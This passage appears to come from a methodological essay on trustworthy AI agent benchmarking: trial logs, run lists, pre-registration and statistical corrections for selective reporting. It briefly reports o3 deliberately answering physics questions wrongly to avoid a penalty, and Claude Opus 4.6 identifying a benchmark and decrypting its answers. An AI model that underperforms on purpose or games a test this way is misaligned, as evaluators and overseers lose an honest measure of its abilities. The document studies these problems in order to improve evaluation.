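*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) makes a similar case for tests that involve no agent. It proposes that evaluators publish each question, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. To show that this is feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

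Analysts can use such data to find bad questions. For each question, they calculate the correlation, across models, between the score on that question and the total score on all the others. A good question has a clearly positive correlation, because models that do well overall tend to get it right. A correlation that is near zero or negative suggests an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key. The paper found such questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, using the results of 66 models.

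Another analysis concerned a test of simple deduction from the bAbI benchmark, with questions such as what a particular wolf is afraid of. The questions should all have measured the same skill, but they formed three clusters according to the correct answer: one for "sheep", one almost entirely for "wolf", and one for "mouse" and "cat". The scores partly reflected which animals a model tended to name, and an average score could not have shown this.

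The same methods could work on agent tasks, but they require results from many agents. With 13 models, as in the airline study, the correlation for a useless task would have a standard error of about 0.29, so it could easily look like a good task. Researchers would have to pool results from several teams, which is difficult when every team stores them differently.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a shared format and a public database for benchmark results. By May 2026, the database held results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, originally in 31 formats. Each record describes one run, and an optional companion file has a row for every question or trial, including an agent's tool calls. The record gives the companion file's row count and its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. It also has separate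 fields for when the run took place and when the record was created.

Records of individual trials help to explain conflicting scores. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, an established collection of tests, and compared the responses with the official ones. On one benchmark, the official responses from the model Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the new ones contained text and scored slightly higher. On another, the two runs used different questions even though they followed the same procedure.

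Much of the database is less informative. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* explains that contributors can leave fields blank so that incomplete but valuable results are not lost. The service or company that ran the model is missing from 98% of the rows. A common format makes trials easier to share but cannot recover details that the original evaluators never released.

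### What a trial record should contain

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe spending an afternoon on two SWE-bench Verified scores that differed by about ten points, supposedly for the same model. The evaluators had used different scaffolds, one of which had since changed, and the published material was not enough to tell whether the scores were comparable.

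They then scored the disclosures in 12 benchmark papers from 0 to 1. The eight agent papers averaged 0.38, and the four older papers on question-answering or short programming tests averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers reported the tokens, time or money its trials used, and none identified the exact software environment by its hash. Several gave only a version label, which a developer can later attach to different software. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and the sample is small, so the averages are only a rough guide.

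The table combines their proposed fields with those in *Every Eval Ever* and the parts of a log that Kirgis and colleagues consider necessary.

| Part of the record | Fields | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | run, task and attempt numbers; benchmark version | recount the score; find missing trials; calculate pass@k and pass^k |
| Agent | exact model, provider and date; scaffold version; prompts, tools and settings | decide whether two scores are comparable |
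| Environment | hash of the software image; limits on time, memory and tokens | repeat the trial under the same conditions |
| Events | every message, tool call, response and error, with times | look for cheating, refusals and crashes; apply another exclusion rule |
| Ending | reason for stopping; final submission; final state of the environment | regrade the work with a corrected grader |
| Grading | grader version, input, instructions and verdict | estimate how often the grader is wrong |
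| Cost | tokens, tool calls, time and price | calculate the cost of each success |

Suppose the team that scored 50% on the invented benchmark publishes such a record for each of its 100 trials. A reader who can give an agent only half an hour can count the passes that finished within that time. If eight of the 50 took longer, the score under the shorter limit is 42%, although an agent that knew about the limit might have worked differently. If the trials cost $1.84 each, the average on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the team paid $3.68 per success. If a rival team has also published its records, a reader can compare the two agents task by task.

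### Runs that the team did not publish

To check whether the team chose its published run from several, readers also need a list of every run it started, including those it abandoned. Suppose the invented team's list looks like this:

| Run | Started | Scaffold version | Trials finished | Passed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 February, 09:10 | 1.0 | 100 | 44 | complete |
| 2 | 11 February, 14:30 | 1.1 | 31 | 11 | stopped by the team |
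| 3 | 11 February, 17:05 | 1.1 | 100 | 50 | complete and published |

The new scaffold may explain the improvement between runs 1 and 3. Run 2 is more troubling, because the team stopped it after a poor start and restarted with the same agent. If the agent passed 16 of the same 31 tasks in run 3, averaging its two attempts at those tasks reduces the overall score from 50% to 47.5%. The team may have had a good reason to stop, such as a network failure. The list should give the reason and link to the unfinished logs so readers can judge.

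Kapoor and colleagues give such a total. Their main analysis covers 142 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark out of 186 runs. The other 44 include combinations they could not complete for every model, and an appendix reports results from some of these.

A team that compiles its list of runs after seeing the results could easily leave some out. The list is more convincing if the harness adds an entry automatically at the start of each run, numbers the entries consecutively, and sends them to an outside archive that records the time. When the run ends, the harness can add the hashes of the log files. Deleting a run would then leave a gap in the numbers, and an edited log would no longer match its recorded hash. *Every Eval Ever* has some of these protections. Each run has its own identifier, and nobody can delete or overwrite a record once the database has accepted it. But contributors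 still decide which runs to submit.

Even an automatic list would not include a run the team did in a different harness. Comparing the list with the model provider's bills might expose many unlisted runs, but probably not a few cheap ones. The list still makes selection harder to conceal and lets an honest team show what it did.

### Is log analysis worth the effort?

Kirgis and colleagues consider three objections to log analysis itself. One is that developers should build better benchmarks instead. They reply that designers cannot foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks become longer and agents more capable.

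Another objection is that success by an unexpected route is still success. One reply is that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. This reply is persuasive when the route exists only in the test, like a published answer key, but less so when the route would also be available at work. An employer might be pleased, for example, if an agent found an existing repair online instead of writing a new one. Logs let readers decide which successes to count for their own purposes.

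The third objection is that language models have to read most of the logs, and they make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one behaviour in a finished log is much easier than completing a long task, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than additional runs. The airline study supports a limited version of this claim. The models found nearly all the tasks that people considered faulty, but they also flagged many sound ones, so they were useful for narrowing the search but not for making the final decision about which tasks were faulty.

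### The costs of openness

Publishing logs creates a risk of contamination that private analysis does not. A log normally includes the task, and the log of a successful trial also includes a worked solution, so both could end up in a model's training data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues, however, that secrecy makes contamination harder to prevent, because developers can only filter out benchmark material that they can recognise. It adds that outsiders can search published responses for signs of contamination. Publication therefore helps developers who want clean training data, but it does not stop others from training on the logs through carelessness or to raise their scores.

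Some logs are dangerous to publish because a successful trial on a cybersecurity task may amount to instructions for an attack. UK AISI kept its tasks private and did not name the models, but it published figures on refusals, tool use and log length. Other evaluators could learn from the refusal problem, although they could not check the finding or tell which model it concerned.

Logs can also contain personal data, passwords or a company's confidential prompts. Kirgis and colleagues suggest anonymising the logs and restricting access. But removing text can make a log less useful, since a reader cannot tell whether an agent broke a deleted instruction. A team can limit the loss by marking each deletion, stating what kind of material it removed, and giving each name its own substitute that stays the same throughout.

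Evaluators may be unable to publish a model's reasoning because the developer gives them only a summary or nothing. Readers then lose useful evidence, since an agent's intentions may appear in its reasoning before they affect its actions. In one test by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because doing too well would bring a penalty. A reader who saw only the wrong answers might have blamed a lack of knowledge. Evaluators can still release the actions, tool outputs and final results, and state whether the reasoning is complete, summarised or missing. Those records would have been enough to find the leaked examples in τ-bench and the refusals at UK AISI.

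Storage is a minor obstacle to releasing every trial, and labour is a greater one. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs contain about 2.5 billion tokens, or roughly 10 gigabytes of text at four characters per token. The evaluators already have the responses, but someone has to convert them to a common format, check them, remove sensitive material and answer questions. Automatic converters reduce this work, and reuse can offset some of it. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the results in their database would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, depending mainly on the model's price. Their estimate assumes short questions and answers, so agent trials would cost far more to repeat.

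### Open, delayed, encrypted and restricted release

A team that cannot publish everything at once has several alternatives.

| Form of release | Who can check the result | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | anyone, immediately | nothing | tasks and solutions may leak into training or later tests |
| Delayed | anyone, after a set period | tasks still in use | people may act on the score before anyone can check it |
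| Encrypted | anyone with the key | tasks that software might copy by accident | a public key gives little protection against a capable agent |
| Restricted | approved researchers | dangerous, private or licensed material | everyone else has to trust the approved researchers |

BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, illustrates the weakness of encryption. Its developers published the questions and answers in encrypted form along with the means to decrypt them, which kept the plain text out of ordinary web searches. When Anthropic examined the logs of its Claude Opus 4.6 model, it found that some answers had leaked anyway, through research papers that quoted them. In a few other cases, the model had searched for a long time without success, raised the possibility that the question came from a test, identified the benchmark, and decrypted the answers using the public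 code. Anthropic could discover this only because it had the logs. Encryption with a published key can prevent accidental copying, but it no longer keeps answers from an agent that can search the web and run programs.

Restricted access protects the tasks better, but someone has to approve the researchers. If the team that produced the score approves them, it can turn away its critics. An independent archive with published rules would be more credible. Delayed release avoids this problem if the team commits to a release date in advance.

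A team can also combine these methods. The invented team could immediately publish its run list, the result and cost of every trial, and the hash of every log. It could release the full logs for 80 of the 100 tasks and keep the other 20 private until it retires the benchmark. Readers could then check the private logs against the hashes to see whether anyone had altered them. The private tasks could also help detect contamination, because a contaminated model should do better on the public ones. But this test is weak with so few tasks. For an agent that passes about half of each group, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 12.5 points, so a gap smaller than about 25 points could easily be due to chance.

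## The case for fixing the choices before the run

Pre-registration lets readers compare the published result with the plan that the team filed before the run. A complete list of runs shows how many times the team tried, but not which result it meant to report before it saw the scores.

### Pre-registration in medicine and psychology

Medicine adopted the practice first. Drug companies have an incentive to show that their products work, and for years many withheld or played down unfavourable trials. Regulators in most countries now require companies to register a trial's methods and analysis plan in advance. ClinicalTrials.gov, an American registry that opened in 2000, holds more than half a million entries.

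Psychology followed after many of its findings failed to replicate. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes a large replication project from 2015, in which 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results but only 36% of the repeats did, with effects about half as large. Much of the blame fell on ordinary flexibility rather than fraud, because researchers had been deciding whom to exclude, when to stop collecting data and which outcome to report after seeing how each choice affected the result. Doing this until a result becomes significant is called p-hacking. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) gives the example of a Cornell laboratory that became famous for findings about eating habits, such as that larger plates make people overeat. Investigators found that its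 staff had often sliced and reanalysed data until an effect appeared, and 18 of its papers were retracted.

A psychologist who pre-registers a study uploads the hypotheses, methods, exclusion criteria and analysis plan to a dated archive before collecting data. These can stay hidden until publication, when the paper links to them. In a stricter version, the Registered Report, reviewers assess the plan before the study begins. Researchers may still run other analyses, but they label them exploratory. According to Vaccaro, registered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than unregistered ones. This may be because registration reduces selective reporting, or because careful researchers register more often.

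### Why a plan protects less once the model is out

A pre-registered plan constrains a psychologist because nobody has tested the participants yet, but anyone can test a released model before filing a plan. A team can run the benchmark privately, find the set-up that scores best, file a plan for that set-up, run it again and publish the result as "pre-registered". At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average price per trial, one private run of the invented 100-task benchmark would cost $184.

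Some economists have concluded that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion, because high costs used to limit how many variants a researcher could try, and cheap experiments need some other limit. But low costs also make it easy to run the experiment before filing a plan. Registering a plan for a released model therefore mostly helps teams that want to be restrained, because it can stop them from drifting towards a flattering result without noticing.

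Vaccaro lists 31 choices that allow such drift. The list is for behavioural experiments, in which models play economic games or answer survey questions, but nearly all of it applies to agent benchmarks.

| Group | Choices listed | Examples relevant to an agent benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Agent selection | 5 | model version; sampling settings; token and time budget |
| Scaffold and environment | 5 | memory; tools; number of agents; how many trials run at once |
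| Prompts | 5 | wording; worked examples; order of instructions |
| Experimental design | 3 | which tasks to include; trials per task |
| Response processing | 4 | how to read an answer; refusals; retries |
| Analysis | 6 | metric; method of averaging; exclusions |
| Reporting | 3 | omitted models; unreported pilots; discoveries presented as predictions |

To show how much room these choices leave, Vaccaro tested whether models are subject to anchoring, the human tendency to let an initial number pull a later estimate towards it. The experiment had 2,430 versions, which combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On an index where people usually score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ran from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above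 1. Depending on the version chosen, a researcher could have reported strong anchoring, none or the reverse. Some of this spread reflects real differences between models and questions, and the experiment shows only that researchers have the opportunity to choose a result this way, not how often they do it.

### PREP-Eval, stage by stage

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) offers a detailed six-phase procedure for registering AI tests, with one registration after the third phase and another at the end of the sixth.

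In the first phase, the team writes down the purpose of the test and turns it into technical objectives. If the purpose is to choose between two face-recognition systems, the objectives name the accuracy measures, groups of people and lighting conditions to compare. The team also lists its resources, its assumptions and a fallback for each foreseeable problem. In the second phase, the team designs the test. It surveys benchmarks and methods, gives a better reason than popularity for the ones it selects, and specifies the metrics, the statistical analysis and the treatment of uncertainty. In the third phase, the team adds a timetable, collects comments from colleagues and submits the plan so far, without sensitive details, to a time-stamped archive. The registration can be public or open only to chosen reviewers.

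In the fourth phase, the team starts collecting data, first with set-up and pilot tests and then with the full run. Running pilots after registration is valuable for agent benchmarks because any change the team makes in response to a pilot is then a visible departure from a dated plan. In the fifth phase, the team looks over the data, runs the planned analysis and checks its assumptions. In the sixth, it draws conclusions and completes the registration with a final report that explains every deviation.

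Carro and colleagues accept any deviation that the team can explain clearly. This is risky in the fifth phase, where the team may still define criteria for excluding data or tasks after exploring the results. The team has to document the change, but a documented exclusion can inflate the score just as much as a secret one. The exclusion rule for a benchmark score should be in the first registration, and a score that uses a later rule should appear only next to the score under the original rule.

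The evidence for the procedure is limited. Carro and colleagues applied it retrospectively to five published studies and to one hypothetical case, which shows that a team can fill in the forms but not that doing so changes what teams report. They consider it unsuitable for very urgent tests, pure exploration and routine tests with settled methods. A team running an agent benchmark still needs at least a short plan, even if the test looks routine, because the tasks are fixed but the team chooses the scaffold, the budget and much else. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting on AI tests, includes the question of whether developers registered their criteria for selecting and excluding tasks before they built the test.

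### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas and colleagues propose a way to restore the protection that psychologists have. Researchers would develop their procedure on current models, register it with a description of eligible future models, and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. Nobody could have tuned the procedure to that model, because it did not exist when the procedure was registered. The description has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies. It might name model families, a maximum price and a minimum score on some other test, and state what happens if a model gives too many unusable answers.

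Two labelling tasks with known answers tested the idea. In the first, models labelled 100 scientific peer reviews as written by a person or by AI. All the reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the true share of AI reviews was taken to be zero, and a result of 3% or more counted as a false finding. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. An imaginary researcher wanted to show that a diet programme between the two days had worked, but there had been no programme. Calories were lower on the second day in about half the pairs, so a result of 53% or more counted as a false finding.

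Each model did both tasks in 11 configurations. Some configurations used prompts that nudged the model towards the researcher's preferred answer, for instance by suggesting that polished wording may indicate AI. Others supplied examples, presented ten items at once or changed the sampling settings. The 20 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and 14 predated the registration.

The main measure is the mitigation rate, the share of cases in which a configuration that produces a false finding on one model produces none on the next model with valid output. The rate leaves out cases with no such next model. It was 73.9% for the reviews (17 of 23; 95% interval 53.5% to 87.5%) and 72.7% for the diaries (32 of 44; 95% interval 58.2% to 83.7%).

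Those rates should be compared with the rate for a random choice, because a configuration chosen at random would also fail on most models. The random-choice rate can be calculated from the published results for each model and configuration.

| Task | False findings among all usable combinations | False findings that recurred on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 of 197 (12%) | 6 of 23 (26%) |
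| Food diaries | 44 of 184 (24%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

On the reviews, a configuration that had misled one model was about twice as likely as an average one to mislead the next, so the manipulation partly carried over. On the diaries, it was hardly more likely than average. The 53% threshold is so close to 50% that someone labelling 100 pairs by tossing a coin would reach it 31% of the time. Only two of the 44 false findings reached 59%, the level at which a standard one-sided test on 100 pairs becomes significant. Many of the others were probably due to luck and would not have lasted in a fresh test. Thomas and colleagues chose the low threshold to detect small shifts, and they report that the mitigation rate stays high at most other thresholds.

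The diary results support fixing the configuration in advance more strongly than they support the claim that manipulation rarely transfers. A researcher free to choose a configuration after seeing the results could have reported a false finding on 15 of the 18 models with usable answers, while one who had to commit beforehand would have succeeded about a quarter of the time. Waiting for a newer model would not have helped, since four of the six models released after the registration still produced a false finding in at least one configuration.

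Thomas and colleagues also considered a cunning researcher who registers the configuration with the most extreme result on the latest model, or the one that has worked most often so far. The mitigation rate was still at least 60% overall and at least 50% within each developer's models, although some of those groups were very small. To check that the protocol does not also suppress real effects, they resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. The effect appeared again on the next model about as often as it did in a second measurement on the same model.

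They then followed their own protocol, which they registered on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out. Seven configurations had produced false findings on GPT-5.4, the last model before the registration, and six of them did not on Grok 4.20. This is encouraging, but all seven cases come from one pair of models. The paper also discloses that GPT-5.4 was missing from the registered list of pilot models because it was so new. With the previous model, GPT-5.3 Chat, the result would have been five out of five, so the departure did not make the protocol look better.

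Nobody has shown that this works for agents. The models in the study chose between two labels for a piece of text, without tools or an environment. It is unknown whether a scaffold tuned to one model also raises the next model's score. A lower score on the next model would also be harder to interpret. The labelling tasks were designed to have no real effect, so when an apparent effect disappeared, that was always a correction. An agent's score might fall because the earlier score was inflated or because the scaffold does not suit the new model, as the R2E-Gym scaffold did not suit Devstral-2. The protocol also cannot remove faults in the benchmark itself, such as a grader that accepts an empty file.

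### A registration for the invented benchmark

Suppose the invented team plans a new run on version 1.1 of its benchmark, in which it has repaired two of the three faults in its notice. It could file this plan:

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Date | filed in a public registry on 4 May, before any trial in the new run |
| Earlier testing | three runs in February, with 44 of 100, 11 of 31 and 50 of 100 passed; all logs published |
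| Tasks and grader | all 100 tasks; version 1.1 of both, identified by hash; a second score without the five tasks whose solutions were online |
| Agent | exact model version; scaffold 1.1, with prompts, tools and settings attached |
| Budget | one hour and one million tokens per trial; fixed memory and processor limits |
| Trials and retries | five trials per task; no fresh start if the agent gives up |
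| Exclusion rule | rerun a trial only if the harness recorded a machine or provider failure before the agent finished; after two failed reruns, count it as a failure; time-outs, refusals and invalid commands also count as failures |
| Broken tasks | no repairs during the run; afterwards, two reviewers who do not know the scores judge each reported fault and read 20 random passes and 20 random failures; any correction applies to every agent; the original score stays first, with the corrected one beside it |
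| Primary metric | average share of trials passed; the share of tasks passed on all five tries is secondary |
| Comparison | the rival's agent, run in the same fortnight under the same limits; claim a lead only if the 95% interval for the paired difference excludes zero |
| Stopping rule | stop after 500 trials per agent; nobody sees scores before then; if the money runs out, publish the finished trials as an incomplete run |
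| Publication | by 30 June, whatever the result, with a dated list of departures from the plan |

The 1,000 trials would cost $1,840 at the same average price. If the agent's chances of success are spread evenly across the tasks, as in Miller's worked case, five trials per task reduce the standard error of its score from 5 points to 3.4.

The exclusion rule relies on events that the harness records, so nobody has to decide whether a disappointing trial "really" counts. *Priced, not passed* (2026), a test of accounting agents, had gaps in its plan. After the freeze, when the plan was supposed to be final, a provider's usage limit stopped some runs. The plan also had no rule for simulated cases that an agent lost by issuing an invalid action. Letting those losses stand was strict and reasonable, but the paper reports that this was decided after the plan was written.

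Reruns need a limit as well, or a team can keep trying until one works. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), one of 15 planned measurements had failed four times. Before the fifth attempt, the researchers logged that they would record the result as missing if it failed again. It did, so they lost the largest software project in their comparison and had only four left.

Fixing choices in advance can also keep researchers from telling a more impressive story. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) tested a monitor for a deployed AI agent, with a rule that assigned days to conditions based on a particular data field. That field did not yet exist on the day the monitor first took full effect, so the researchers excluded the most dramatic day of the study. They also declined to report "100% precision" for a quiet period with no alarms, because precision can't be measured without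 alarms. Both decisions followed from rules they had written before they knew how those rules would affect the results.

Repairs are harder to plan because nobody knows in advance what will be broken. The reviewers in the invented example read passes as well as failures, because repairs based only on failures would tend to raise the score. A registered grader may also turn out to be wrong. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting information, set its rule for matching answers in advance and ran the test once. One prediction failed on one dataset and held on another. The researchers later found the rule too lenient and stopped treating either result as evidence, but they published both, so readers can see that the correction ruled out a success as well as a failure.

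### How much a dated plan proves

"Preregistered" can describe very different records. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) uses the term for local files with dates or hashes, and states that no public service was involved. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) points out that a hash cannot show when someone calculated it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) relies on a version-control history, where the dates come from the author's own computer, and acknowledges that an external registry would have been stronger.

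Outside timestamps solve that problem. For *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), two independent timestamping authorities certified the hash of the plan. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) provides a public chain of plans, amendments and results, and states which runs the researchers had not yet seen at each plan or amendment. Readers need this information because an amendment made before a run is much less suspicious than one made after it. However, timestamps cannot rule out an earlier private run.

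Even well-documented plans are rarely followed exactly. *Luck Is Not Skill* had to amend its plan because the frozen text called for saved versions of a model that no longer existed, and it admits that its log of later changes is incomplete. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* discloses that parts of the study had fewer trials than planned and that it chose the statistic for one hypothesis after the result had come out reversed. The main run in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) used a different scaffold and outcome measure from those planned, so the researchers reported it as a null result and then did a second run that followed the plan.

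*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) reports a pilot that shows how much can depend on a small change. An agent had six rounds to improve a website's sign-up page, while a simulator it could not reach counted the resulting sign-ups. Depending on the version of the experiment, the decision to keep each edit rested on the agent's own report, a stronger model's reading of the work, or the simulator's count. Each version ran three times. Park and Choi recorded their hypotheses and thresholds before measuring but did not complete the freeze that their own registration document required. They disclose this and call the pilot exploratory.

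The draft plan defined false progress as accepting a change that left sign-ups exactly the same, and the paper widened the definition to include changes that reduced them. Under the new definition, 56% of the changes accepted on the agent's word were false progress, compared with none of those accepted on the simulator's count. That gap easily exceeded the 20 points the main hypothesis required. Under the draft definition, the rate was zero in all three versions, because every unproductive change that was accepted had reduced sign-ups. Park and Choi concede that the hypothesis could not be decided under that definition. A second prediction, that a strong judge would come within five points of the simulator, failed by a wide margin under the new definition. It would have held under the draft definition, but only because every rate was zero.

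The new definition makes more sense, since accepting a harmful change is a worse mistake than accepting a useless one, and Park and Choi give the main result under both definitions. But without a frozen copy, readers can be less sure that nothing else changed. The paper's abstract also calls a hypothesis "preregistered", which suggests a firmer commitment than they made.

### Ways around a plan, and the price of keeping to it

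A vague plan leaves choices open. "We will exclude failed runs" could cover crashes, time-outs or every trial that went badly. A plan is precise enough if an outsider with only the plan and the logs would arrive at the same score. Registering the analysis code and trying it on invented data, as *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics* did, removes much of the ambiguity but not all of it. The registered script in *Priced, not passed* had to be edited after the freeze because it did not apply some of the registered rules.

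A team can also abandon a plan whose result it dislikes, or file several plans privately and reveal only the one that worked. Registries make this harder. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted, a popular registration service, blocks near-duplicate plans, and that the Open Science Framework makes plans public after an embargo. Outsiders can then look for plans that never led to a report. They can't do this if plans are registered privately, as PREP-Eval allows.

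It is harder to stop a team from filing its plan after a private pilot. Vaccaro's template asks researchers how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Trying 15 prompts is not misconduct, but readers should know that the registered prompt was the best of 15. A dishonest team can lie, although a specific false statement is riskier than silence. Waiting to run the study on the next model requires less trust. Tasks that someone else writes after the plan is filed could serve the same purpose, because the team cannot have rehearsed on them. If neither is possible, the remaining option is to correct the results statistically afterwards.

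Vaccaro argues that publishing the code, which some people propose as a substitute for fixing the choices in advance, lets anyone rerun the experiment and confirm the published result but does not reveal the other prompts, models and settings that the team tried first.

Plans need not discourage discovery, which is the opposite worry. Many important findings about agents were surprises, including the leaked examples that led the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's team to drop a scaffold. With a plan, the team could still have dropped it and would have reported the decision as a departure from the plan. Plans can also specify changes that depend on pilot results. One of Vaccaro's examples adds context if pilot accuracy is below 20% and switches to harder questions from a reserve set if it is above 90%. A team unsure which scaffold is fairest can register all three, with a rule for combining the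 scores.

Waiting for the next model is a more serious obstacle for developers. A company launching a model wants a score for that model, not for whatever a rival releases next. It could file its plan before training ends and name its own forthcoming model as eligible. But its staff will have tested intermediate versions, which probably resemble the finished model far more than a rival's model would, so the plan would offer weaker protection. Independent evaluators can wait more easily. Across the four companies that Thomas and colleagues followed, someone registering on a random day would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next model, with a median of 10.3. For Anthropic's models alone, the release dates imply an average of about 28 days.

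A public leaderboard that tests every major release would hardly have to wait, since it could file one plan and apply it to each model as it appears. It would still need to amend the plan occasionally. The first amendment in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics* was needed because a provider no longer accepted the registered temperature setting.

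## The case for correcting scores for unseen selection

If a team files no plan, or files one after a private pilot, readers see one score and have no record of the scores it beat. Although readers cannot recover those scores, they can use statistics to estimate how much a team would typically gain by publishing the best of several, and to check whether a published lead is too large for that gain to explain.

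### What luck adds to the best of several tries

Suppose a team tests k variants of its agent, perhaps with different prompts, and publishes the highest score. Suppose also that the variants are equally good, so that only luck separates them. If each score has standard error s and each pair of scores has correlation r, the highest score overstates the variants' true success rate by an average of about

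s × √(1 − r) × Eₖ

where Eₖ is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The factor √(1 − r) appears because a share r of the variance in each score comes from luck that all the variants have in common. Shared luck moves every score together, so it cannot decide which variant wins, and on average it adds nothing. The winner is the variant with the most luck of its own.

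On the invented benchmark of 100 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, and E₁₀ is about 1.54. If the scores of ten variants are independent, the best one is too high by an average of 5 × 1.54 = 7.7 points. If they have a correlation of 0.9, it is too high by an average of 5 × √0.1 × 1.54 = 2.4 points.

| Variants tried | Overstatement if r = 0 | if r = 0.5 | if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
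| 2 | 2.8 points | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 27 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 8.9 | 4.0 |

The first few tries raise the expected best score the most. If the variants' scores are independent, going from one variant to ten adds 7.7 points, while going from ten to 100 adds only another 4.8.

Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win it and pay too much. The formula gives the average effect among equally good variants. A variant that is much better than the rest will usually win because it is better, and its score will be less inflated. It is also possible that a particular winner's score is not inflated at all.

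Variants that face the same tasks have correlated scores because an easy set of tasks raises all of them and a hard set lowers all of them. Variants built on the same model also tend to fail the same tasks. But luck within each trial is independent, which limits the correlation. In Miller's example, where success rates are evenly spread, the choice of tasks accounts for only a third of the variance. Two runs of the same agent with one trial per task would therefore have a correlation of 1/3, and the best of ten such runs would score 6.3 points too high on average. With five trials per task, the luck within trials would partly average out, and the excess would fall to 2.8 points. The correlation is higher for agents that almost always pass some tasks and almost always fail the others.

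Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated equally good variants with a true success rate of 59.6% on 500 questions. The best score was too high by an average of 1.5 points among three variants, 3.1 among ten and 4.0 among 50. The formula gives 1.6, 3.0 and 4.3 for this set-up, where the correlation is about 0.23. In a simulated contest between two equally good systems, one team published the best of 50 variants and its rival the best of three. The team with 50 came out ahead 94% of the time.

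### Selection among public entries

The winner's curse also affects leaderboards where every entry is public, because the top score is the highest of many noisy ones. This case is easier to correct. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) uses each entry's result on each task to estimate how much the leader benefited from the particular tasks in the benchmark.

For SWE-bench Verified, their program draws 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and ranks all 173 entries on that sample. It then subtracts the leading entry's score on the full benchmark from its score on the sample. A positive difference means that the entry led partly because the sample suited it. The program averages the difference over 5,000 samples and multiplies it by √(268/500), because luck affects scores more on a small sample than on the full benchmark. The samples have to be smaller than the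 benchmark because the usual method, which draws as many tasks as the benchmark contains, can fail when several entries are nearly tied.

The correction lowered the score of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. That is a small change, but the leaderboard's top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the correction. Xu and colleagues could not distinguish the leaders from 11 other entries. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

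To test the method, they ranked the entries on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The size of the correction is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified would need about 4,500 tasks to reduce it from 0.9 points to 0.3.

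However, each entry counts as one candidate, even if its developer privately tested 20 versions and submitted the best, so the corrected score of 78.3% could still be too high.

### How many hidden variants a lead could survive

A reader who knew how many variants a developer had tried could raise the standard of proof accordingly. Because outsiders do not know this number, Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, ask how many variants the developer could have tried before the published lead stopped being convincing. Their approach resembles the "file-drawer number", which the psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed in 1979 to judge how many unpublished null results it would take to overturn a published finding.

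In their model, a developer privately scores k variants and submits the best, which then appears on the leaderboard next to a fixed rival. Let r be the correlation between the scores of any two variants, and b the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's. If every score is measured in units of its standard error, then

variant v's score = μᵥ + √b Z + √(r − b) F + √(1 − r) εᵥ

rival's score = μ₀ + √b Z + √(1 − b) ε₀

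Here μᵥ and μ₀ are the true abilities. The other letters are independent standard normal draws that represent luck. Z affects every system's score, because some sets of tasks are easier. F affects only the developer's variants, because they resemble each other. Each ε affects a single system. The published lead, M, is the highest variant's score minus the rival's, so Z cancels out.

The null hypothesis, which a convincing lead has to rule out, is that none of the k variants is truly better than the rival. Yang and Chen calculate the chance of a large lead in the worst case that this hypothesis allows, where all the variants are exactly as good as the rival. Making any of them worse would only reduce the chance. The probability that the lead exceeds m is then

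Pr(M > m) = E[1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − r))ᵏ]

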